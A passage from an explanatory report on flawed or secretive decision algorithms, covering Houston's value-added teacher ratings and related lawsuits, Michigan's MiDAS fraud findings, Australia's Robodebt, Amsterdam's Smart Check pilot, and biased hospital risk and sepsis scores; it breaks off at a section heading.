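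Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith, who heard the case, called this "house-of-cards fragility". That probably overstates the typical effect, since one bad record among many thousands barely moves an average, and a mistake in the data for a teacher's own pupils would harm her much more. But SAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and a teacher at −2.01 got a different rating from one at −1.99, so even a small error could change a rating. Smith was right that a teacher could not rule out an error in her score without seeing everyone's data.

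### The 2017 ruling and the settlement

The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014 under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process. A teacher's right to keep working under a contract can count as property. The district asked the court to reject the case without a trial, and Smith ruled on the four claims in May 2017.

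The procedural due process claim survived. Teachers facing dismissal are entitled to know the reason in enough detail to show any error, and Smith found that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

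The other three claims failed. The teachers argued that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of effective teaching, but the constitutional test is very lenient and lets governments use "blunt tools". Rothstein had also conceded that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test-score growth. Smith rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. The equal protection claim was about supervisors adjusting their observation ratings. Smith did not think this classified people, and said the system would pass the same lenient test anyway.

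The ruling therefore dealt with whether a teacher could check the calculation. Smith expressly treated whether a correct score measures good teaching as a separate question. He ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had violated the Constitution, but he did not finally decide that claim.

The Houston school district and the teachers' union settled their lawsuit in October 2017. The district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, published by the union's national body, the AFT, the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district could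 therefore use a formula that teachers could check, although the local union's president said that none of the district's contractors was willing or able to meet that standard.

Publishing a rating formula may do little to settle disputes over it. Florida prints its value-added formula in its rules, but teachers there still sued because their ratings depended on subjects they did not teach or on pupils who were not theirs. The appeals court accepted that the model might be a poor way to improve teaching but upheld it as rational.

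### Whether value-added scores measure good teaching

The best evidence for the proxy comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014), an earlier version of which SAS cites. Chetty and his colleagues linked school records for more than a million children to their adult tax records. Having a teacher one standard deviation better on value-added for a single year raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3% and made them more likely to go to college. The researchers estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's combined lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value. A district that has to identify those teachers from noisy scores would gain less.

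Rothstein had already found a serious problem with such models in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). He used a falsification test, which looks for an effect that cannot exist, in this case the effect of fifth-grade teachers on what their pupils had learned in fourth grade. When he ran common value-added models on data from North Carolina, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on fourth-grade gains. This is probably because schools do not assign pupils to classes at random, so some teachers get pupils who were already improving or falling behind in ways the model does not fully capture.

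Chetty and his colleagues answered with a different test. When a teacher with high value-added moves to a new school or grade, the whole grade's average score should rise by the amount the model predicts, however the school sorts pupils between classrooms. They found that scores rose about as predicted, which implied little bias. Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got the same result, but he also found that the arrival of better teachers coincided with better-prepared pupils. After adjusting for this, he estimated a moderate bias and thought the results on later earnings were too sensitive to support strong conclusions. Chetty and his colleagues replied that the link with pupils' earlier scores was largely mechanical, because some of the same test data had been used to estimate the teachers' value-added.

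Both sides accept that value-added scores contain information about teachers' effects on tests, but they disagree about how much bias remains. The larger problem for Houston is that most of the evidence on pupils' later earnings comes from years when teachers' jobs did not depend on the scores. The scores may predict pupils' futures less well once a principal has to remove every teacher who scores below −2.

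Critics also worry that the model is unfair to teachers of particular groups of pupils. SAS argues that pupils' earlier scores already reflect the effects of poverty, so the model needs no separate adjustment. In its 2019 mathematics data from Michigan, schools' growth scores had little or no correlation with their share of poor pupils. These are the company's own figures and describe whole schools, so they can't rule out unfairness to individual teachers.

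In Houston, teachers of pupils moving from bilingual to English-only classes said they were the most likely to get low scores, and teachers of gifted pupils said their classes had little room to improve. Some compared getting a bonus to winning the lottery. Among surveyed teachers who had changed grades, 46% said their rating had switched between effective and ineffective. These are teachers' own accounts, and Amrein-Beardsley had testified as an expert for the four dismissed teachers in her study, so they are best treated as a reason to check the scores, which the formula's secrecy made very difficult.

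### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Teachers can game a formula without knowing it if they know which way the test scores have to move. The multitask model predicts that teachers will neglect untested work, but some go further and change students' answers.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's elementary schools. They combined two signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then gained little or fell the next, since real learning should mostly last. The second was an odd pattern in the answer sheets, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear without cheating, but the two together are much harder to explain. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each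 year, and that it became more common when the stakes rose.

The city then let them test the method. In 2002 officials retested selected classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected, while classes with large gains but normal answer sheets kept most of their improvement. This is unusually strong evidence of gaming, because officials retested the same pupils without letting teachers handle the answers.

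Cheating in a value-added system can also hurt other teachers. If a fourth-grade teacher inflates her pupils' scores, the model predicts fifth-grade scores that are too high, and the next teacher's rating suffers when the pupils fall short. Keeping the formula secret would not have helped prevent this.

### The national wave of reforms

Houston was early in using test-score growth to rate teachers. A federal grant competition, Race to the Top, encouraged states to adopt the practice, and many passed laws requiring it between 2010 and 2015. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Teacher Evaluation on Achievement and Attainment*, used the different dates on which states adopted these reforms to estimate their effect. They found no average effect on test scores or on how far pupils went in school, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small gains.

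One reason may be that the reforms changed few ratings. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour (2017) found in *Revisiting the Widget Effect* that most of the states they studied still rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory. Principals often knew of more weak teachers than they were willing to report. The average result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a system that dismisses teachers.

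Washington, D.C., did run such a system. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and below the score that put them at risk of dismissal. Those at risk were more likely to leave, and those who stayed got better ratings the following year. The improvement was in the same rating that threatened their jobs, so it alone doesn't show whether they taught better or gamed the rating. Still, the results make it hard to claim that such systems achieve nothing.

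According to EdNC (2017), North Carolina's education board decided in 2016 to drop growth scores from official teacher evaluations. The state was paying SAS about $3 million a year for EVAAS at the time.

### Houston's new ranking, 2025 and 2026

Texas took control of the Houston district in 2023 and appointed Mike Miles as superintendent. His administration has brought test scores back into teachers' ratings, this time with a published rule. The 2025–26 guidebook (Houston ISD, 2025) bases 45% of the rating on classroom observation, 35% on student outcomes, 15% on planning and professionalism, and 5% on a schoolwide plan.

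The student portion no longer depends on one company's index. For most classes in mathematics, reading and science, the district counts how many pupils reach set levels of growth or achievement, then ranks the teacher against others in the same group. A teacher at the 39th percentile on all three measures gets 17 of the 35 points, while teachers at the 40th and the 91st both get 22. The new formula therefore still has sharp jumps in points between bands. Counting pupils who pass a threshold also gives teachers a reason to concentrate on those close to it.

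Teachers of subjects without a standard test choose a learning target from a district list and submit their own pupils' results, which an evaluator approves. The Chicago study suggests that this process should be checked carefully.

The district then ranks teachers by total score and assigns a fixed share to each level. The lowest 3% are "unsatisfactory", the next 37% fall into two "progressing" levels, and the top 60% are "proficient" or better. If every teacher improved equally, 40% would still fall below proficient. The district argues that fixed shares prevent inflated ratings and give teachers of different subjects an equal chance, and Kraft and Gilmour's findings show that inflation is a real problem. But the ranking keeps a weakness of the old system. Although teachers can now read the rule, they would need everyone else's scores to verify their level. One teacher's inflated result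 can also push an honest colleague down a level.

Most teachers in the bottom 3% will not be allowed to teach in the district the following year, the Defender Network reports. From 2026–27 the rating levels also set returning teachers' salaries, which range from $70,000 to $101,000, according to Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained*. Lehrer-Small reports that teachers can move only one step a year on the pay scale, and the district has promised not to cut anyone's salary over a lower rating in the first four years. The union's president, Jackie Anderson, objects in ABC13's *HISD prepares to pay teachers based on their students' performance* that one teacher could earn $20,000 more than another on the judgment of someone who isn't in the classroom with them.

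Texas also pays bonuses statewide to teachers with high ratings, and larger ones in poor and rural schools. *What Does it Cost to Convince Top Teachers to Switch* (Sparks, 2026) describes a working paper by Patrick Massey of Michigan State University that followed nearly 40,000 of these teachers. Those who started in low-income schools were more likely to leave for wealthier ones, although the state wanted good teachers to work with the pupils who needed them most.

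It is too early to judge Houston's new pay plan, and its effects will be hard to separate from those of the district's other changes. Dey and Reid (2026) report in *Houston ISD's state takeover playbook is costing a fortune* that Fonville Middle School earned its first A rating from the state after hiring learning coaches, buying new equipment and lengthening the school day. Over the same three years, the district lost 21,000 students, a faster decline than in comparable city districts.

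## Benefit-fraud detection in Michigan, Australia and Amsterdam

Agencies that pay unemployment or welfare benefits can pay people who do not qualify or wrongly accuse people who do. Michigan, Australia and Amsterdam all used software to find wrong payments, but they differed widely in how much they kept secret. Unlike Houston's school district, Michigan's agency could read its system's rules because it had written them, but the people it accused could not. Australian officials used simple arithmetic and did not disclose legal advice against it. Amsterdam published its system's design and tested the system for bias before relying on it.

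### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency aimed to pay the right people the right amount and to punish those who lied to get more. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not detect, so the agency relied on two proxies, a mismatch between records and a person's response to a form.

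Judge David Lawson, who handled the main federal lawsuit, called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. The software followed "logic trees", fixed rules that lead from each answer to a set result.

A case began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a discrepancy between someone's benefits and the wages employers had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her partial dissent from a federal appeals court's ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (6th Cir. 2023). A woman receives benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS divides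 the $1,300 by 13 and treats her as having earned $100 every week, which makes her honest reports for the weeks in January when she had no work look false.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire about "possible ineligibility or disqualification", which did not contain the word "fraud". One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" had no effect. Another was why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from.

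| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for me | Fraud |
| I had not been paid yet, gave net instead of gross pay, did not understand the reporting rules, or thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

None of the answers was "because I qualified". An honest person who had lost a job could easily have ticked "I needed the money".

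People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. The U.S. Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings involved people who did not reply. People could fail to reply for many innocent reasons. MiDAS searched six years back, so it often sent notices to people who had stopped claiming long before, at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked.

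MiDAS usually made its findings at night. It then sent three notices, two of them with the same title. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days got a demand for payment. The state could then seize their tax refunds, followed by part of their wages.

Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, so the process was not always fully automatic. An examiner opened the case against Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff. A summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) describes MiDAS as automatically finding fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter when they had earned wages. That was an early allegation, and later evidence shows that the questionnaire came between the income discrepancy and the fraud finding.

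### Lost records and unanswered calls

MiDAS also missed evidence that people had already sent in. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, reports that records apparently went missing or became unreadable when the agency moved data from its 30-year-old mainframe. Faxed documents went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read.

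Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly told the agency that he quit his job, but MiDAS still issued a fraud finding against him. An administrative law judge threw out the finding in April 2014, after the agency's representative conceded there was no fraud. Other judges reported similar problems that summer. The agency kept issuing automatic findings for another 15 months, and officials later refused to say what had gone wrong.

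People who tried to find out what they had done wrong had little success. The notices gave a phone number, but according to Batchelder, state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of the calls unanswered. She adds that people who appealed arrived at their hearings without any information about the case against them.

### What the 93% error rate covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) traces this to a review of 22,427 cases in which the computer had determined fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases over the same period, so the 22,427 reviewed were fewer than half.

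*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives a fuller count. It covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the accused had not appealed.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

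That makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases reviewed. Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, which brings the total number of cases to 67,739. According to Batchelder, the state later gave the court a figure of 67,740 fraud adjudications, one more than this total.

The 85% figure is a better estimate for the automatic findings than 93% because it covers almost twice as many cases. In *Automated Stategraft*, Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented many of the accused, goes too far when she applies the 93% figure to more than 60,000 findings.

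Adding a person to the process helped less than one might expect. Almost half of the investigators' findings were still wrong, and they may have been better than the software's partly because the investigators had different cases. Lawson notes that staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they could also treat an unanswered form as proof of a lie.

The state's main defence is that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it says, the wages that employers reported had not been earned in the weeks when the person claimed. If so, many of the accused did owe some money, and 85% is the error rate for findings of fraud, not of overpayment. This distinction greatly affected how much people had to pay. The state did not publish a breakdown of the cases, and it was facing lawsuits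 when it gave this explanation.

### The penalties and the penalty fund

Claimants who had made a mistake had to repay the benefits, and those who had committed fraud also had to pay a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more, plus interest of 1% a month. The agency told Cahoo to pay $35,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Stephen Geskey, a former director of the agency, testified that most states charged penalties of 10 to 15%. Michigan's legislature later cut the maximum penalty to 100% of the overpayment.

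The penalties and interest went into a state fund, and published accounts of its growth seem to contradict each other. Kohl says it rose from $3 million to more than $69 million a year after MiDAS started. The Guardian and Michigan Public report a rise from about $3 million to $155 million, and Batchelder writes that it grew by $152 million while the agency used MiDAS.

These figures are consistent if they are balances at different dates. The $3 million is from 2011, two years before MiDAS. The fund would then have reached $69 million around late 2014 and $155 million by December 2016, more than a year after the automatic findings stopped. Batchelder's $152 million is almost exactly the difference between the 2011 and 2016 balances, so it probably covers five years rather than the 22 months when findings were fully automatic. MiDAS also cannot account for all of that growth, because the state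 had toughened its fraud penalties in 2011. But fines for fraud made up most of the fund, and in December 2016 the legislature voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget.

### Who wanted more fraud findings

Michigan was under pressure to find more fraud before it introduced MiDAS. Michigan Public (2011) reported that state auditors estimated the cost of missed overpayments and fraud during the recession at about $260 million. The state owed the federal government almost $4 billion for jobless benefits. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors thought that staff were too hesitant to accuse people, and the state's 2010 request for bids made it a priority to "reduce the costs of operations". In the first quarter with MiDAS, the state recovered $63 million in overpayments, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

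The agency could see the money coming in almost immediately, but it learned that an accusation was false only if someone appealed, and that took months or years. This delay gave managers a reason to think the system was working. It doesn't prove that anyone set out to accuse innocent people.

The contractor CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project, and a second contractor, FAST Enterprises, wrote the software. CSG recommended spreading income over the quarter, but only if the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a "culture where staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination" and to revise the form so that fewer of the available answers led to a finding of no fraud.

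Following CSG's other advice would have prevented much of the harm. CSG told the agency to say clearly that the form concerned fraud, to include the evidence and the possible penalty, and to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended. The agency did none of this, and it also removed an existing warning that people who did not reply would be found to have committed fraud.

FAST's contract required it to develop the letter templates, but witnesses disagreed about whether its employees helped write the wording, as Lawson noted in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022). An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. The agency could therefore see what its own software did, but the state and its vendors refused to disclose the algorithms to the public.

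Some people inside the agency objected. Geskey, by then its head of policies and procedures, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud but his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director, shut off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. She continued to defend the findings as legal, but the Department of Labor formally concluded in November that they violated federal law.

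State auditors published their own criticism of MiDAS the following February. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes an earlier state report that praised the system because it could operate "without human intervention".

### The lawsuits and the settlement

In an earlier federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collections based on automatic findings and to review the cases. The parties settled in February 2017, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017). By August, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

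The largest later payment came from a class action in Michigan's state courts. The judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class action settlement approved by court of claims* (2024). It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the class would get back more than they had lost (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*), but most of the people wrongly accused were not in the class.

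Cahoo's federal lawsuit was less successful. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs had not lost any benefits they were then receiving, and the notices had given them 30 days to appeal before the state took any money. The majority found no earlier case that made such a procedure clearly illegal, and did not decide whether it violated the Constitution. Batchelder thought a jury should have heard the case because the plaintiffs had not understood, or had never seen, the letters the majority relied on.

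Her argument is stronger as an account of how the process worked. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the accusation. But the plaintiffs' evidence was mixed. Cahoo admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails without reading them, and another plaintiff had misreported her wages, which she said was a mistake.

The four settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The case ended in January 2024, according to Muyskens (2024) in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. Both companies maintained they would have won at trial.

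Kohl says that the agency still collects on some false findings because people did not appeal in time and the findings became final.

### The fraud that Michigan missed

Michigan's later problems show why the agency could not stop looking for fraud. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits across the United States. Auditors found that between January 2020 and October 2022 Michigan paid more than $245 million on claims from ineligible people, such as people in prison (WKAR, *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023).

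Auditors also found that the agency had set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases and might have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. They blamed errors in how the agency had programmed its fraud software. *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, from Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's news service, adds that investigators had not tried to recover money in 96.7% of the cases auditors sampled. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replied that it had fixed or begun to fix the problems, and pointed to 90 fraud convictions and more than $90 million recovered.

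In the spring of 2020, MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, which froze payments to many people who had done nothing wrong. It had therefore not gone from being too strict to being too lenient. A system that cannot tell fraud from an honest mistake can accuse too many people and still miss a large share of the criminals. Changing the number of flags only changes which of the two errors is more common.

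### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's income over periods of up to a year. The welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates benefits by the fortnight, so someone can earn a good wage for half the year and still qualify in the other half. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.

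Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses his job, claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports no income. Averaging his A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a bill for A$5,850 that he does not owe.

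Averaging is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Most people claim benefits in the periods when they earn least, so averaging usually overstates their income in those periods, and the errors do not cancel out across many people.

Staff had previously treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for the missing details. Robodebt made recipients responsible for finding payslips that were sometimes years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system used the average. As in Michigan, officials treated missing information as evidence against the person.

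The government promised savings before anyone had shown that the method worked. Its 2015–16 budget forecast savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare-compliance measures that included the scheme. Those savings depended on finding many debts, so officials who questioned the averaging were also questioning savings already in the budget.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. The proposal that went to cabinet omitted their warning. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice, and the department never asked for a final version.

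The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings about him.

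In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In a later class action, Justice Bernard Murphy found that it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The first settlement, in 2020, included refunds and A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers sought to reopen the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

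### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam planned its Smart Check software with failures like these in mind. It was meant to help staff decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun had unusual access to the project and described it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

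The developers chose a type of model that shows how much each factor adds to an applicant's score. They used 15 factors, such as earlier benefit claims and the applicant's assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. A high score led to an investigation by a caseworker, not a finding of fraud.

Although the developers left out nationality, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others when they tested it on past cases. They gave some cases more weight in the training data, which reduced the difference. The training data also came from people whom caseworkers had already decided to investigate, so it contained little about everyone else, and reweighting could not easily fix this.

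The city then ran the model on real applications for three months in 2023 and compared its flags with the choices caseworkers made on their own. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. It was biased again, but now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Three months of applications is a small sample, so chance may explain part of that change. The city still had no evidence of a benefit that could justify the risk, and it ended the project in November 2023.

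A council representing benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check from early on. Its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects at all, and no bias test could have resolved that objection.

### What secrecy added to the harm

In Michigan, secrecy probably caused many of the false findings. Most of them depended on people not replying to a form that did not mention fraud, the evidence or the consequences of silence. If the agency had followed CSG's advice and explained all three, many more people would presumably have replied. An open version of MiDAS would still have spread wages over the wrong weeks, lost records and written to old addresses, but more people could have pointed out these errors.

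In 2020 a spokesman for the agency told Bridge Michigan that criminals use information about its fraud checks to devise new strategies. That is a reasonable argument for keeping checks on stolen identities secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the logic of the questionnaire, which had almost no value as evidence of fraud. A dishonest person who knew the rules could have ticked "I did not understand how to report my earnings" and avoided the penalty, while an honest person who did not know them ticked "I needed the money".

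Robodebt shows that people can understand a formula and still be unable to stop it. Critics had publicly explained the averaging error by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Officials were hiding the legal advice, and unpublished tribunal decisions also helped them. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The ruling was not published, and the government neither appealed nor changed its method, so other people with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn about it.

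Amsterdam found the problems in its pilot by comparing Smart Check with its own caseworkers, which a city could also do in private. The city's openness did not make the model more accurate, but it meant that outsiders knew what Smart Check was supposed to achieve. This made it much harder for officials to keep using the software after it had failed.

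## Hospital risk scores that predicted the wrong thing

Officials in Michigan and Australia wrote the faulty rules in their fraud checks, but a hospital risk score usually comes from a model that derives its own rule from past patients' records. Its developers choose the outcome it learns to predict, called the label. If the label differs from what the hospital needs to know, the score can mislead doctors even when nobody games it. Two scores widely used in American hospitals had this kind of fault. One predicted spending instead of illness, and the other predicted sepsis partly from signs that a doctor already suspected it.

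### Why cost understates need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments, to patients with several serious illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. The goal is to find the people who will need the most care. Developers often train the software to predict next year's medical costs, because insurers already record costs in dollars and illness has no common unit.

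A bill records only the care a patient received, and Black patients in the United States tend to receive less care than equally ill White patients. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes this gap largely to barriers to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the resulting fault "label bias", which means training a model on a biased stand-in for the outcome that matters.

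Suppose two men have the same heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease, and full treatment for either would cost $12,000 a year. The first lives near a good clinic and gets all of it. The second can't take time off work for appointments and gets half, so his care costs $6,000. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. If the model predicts both men's costs perfectly, it admits the first and leaves out the second. In general:

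cost = cost of full treatment × share of that treatment the patient receives

The second man, who has less access to care, would reach the cutoff only if he needed $20,000 of treatment, while someone with full access would reach it at $10,000. Of two patients with the same score, the one with less access to care is therefore sicker. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because this model already predicts cost without error.

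### What one hospital's records showed

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, Science, 2019) found this pattern in a study of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's commercial score used one year of insurance claims to predict the next year's costs, and did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

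At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients' illnesses were more severe. But patients of both races with the same score later cost about the same, so the score predicted cost accurately. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the model would have passed a conventional validation. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than equally ill White patients.

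Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Some accounts, such as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, describe these figures as if they were a Black patient's chance of getting help.

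The simulation probably overstates what a hospital could achieve by changing the label, because it never admitted a sicker White patient who had also fallen below the cutoff. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The share nearly doubled, though the increase was smaller than in the simulation.

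### Retraining the score with its vendor

The researchers reported their findings to the vendor, which repeated the analysis on its own national data covering about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the researchers and the vendor tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

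*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The vendor's data make it much less likely that the hospital was unusual, although they provide no evidence about other companies' products.

Press reports identified the vendor as Optum, which replied that the cost score was only one of many things to consider when selecting patients, along with the doctor's judgement. Doctors at the hospital corrected only a small part of the bias when they chose whom to enrol.

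Cost is a reasonable thing for some organisations to predict. An insurer, or a health system that pays for its patients' care, can save money by finding expensive patients early, and these programmes exist partly to reduce spending. The patients left out want help with their illnesses, whatever their care costs, so they disagree with the organisation about the goal. But even an organisation that only wanted to save money would probably do better to predict avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, because it can't save much on treatment patients will need anyway.

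### How a doctor's suspicion enters a sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

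One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 the model recalculates, and the new entries push the patient's score above the alert threshold. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the criteria will count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, even though the doctor had ordered the antibiotics 20 minutes before the alert.

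This is called label leakage. Ordinary training does not discourage it, because antibiotics do predict a diagnosis of sepsis, even though the doctor who ordered them learns nothing new from the prediction.

Epic's label had a similar weakness because it defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospital staff assign from what doctors have written in the record. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers who tested the model called this definition imprecise. Both the inputs and the label therefore depended on doctors noticing the illness, even though the model was meant to help them notice it sooner.

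### The first outside test

In 2021, Andrew Wong and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

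With an alert threshold of six, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still flagged patients in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Staff who get that many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model did catch.

### Counting only the predictions made before treatment

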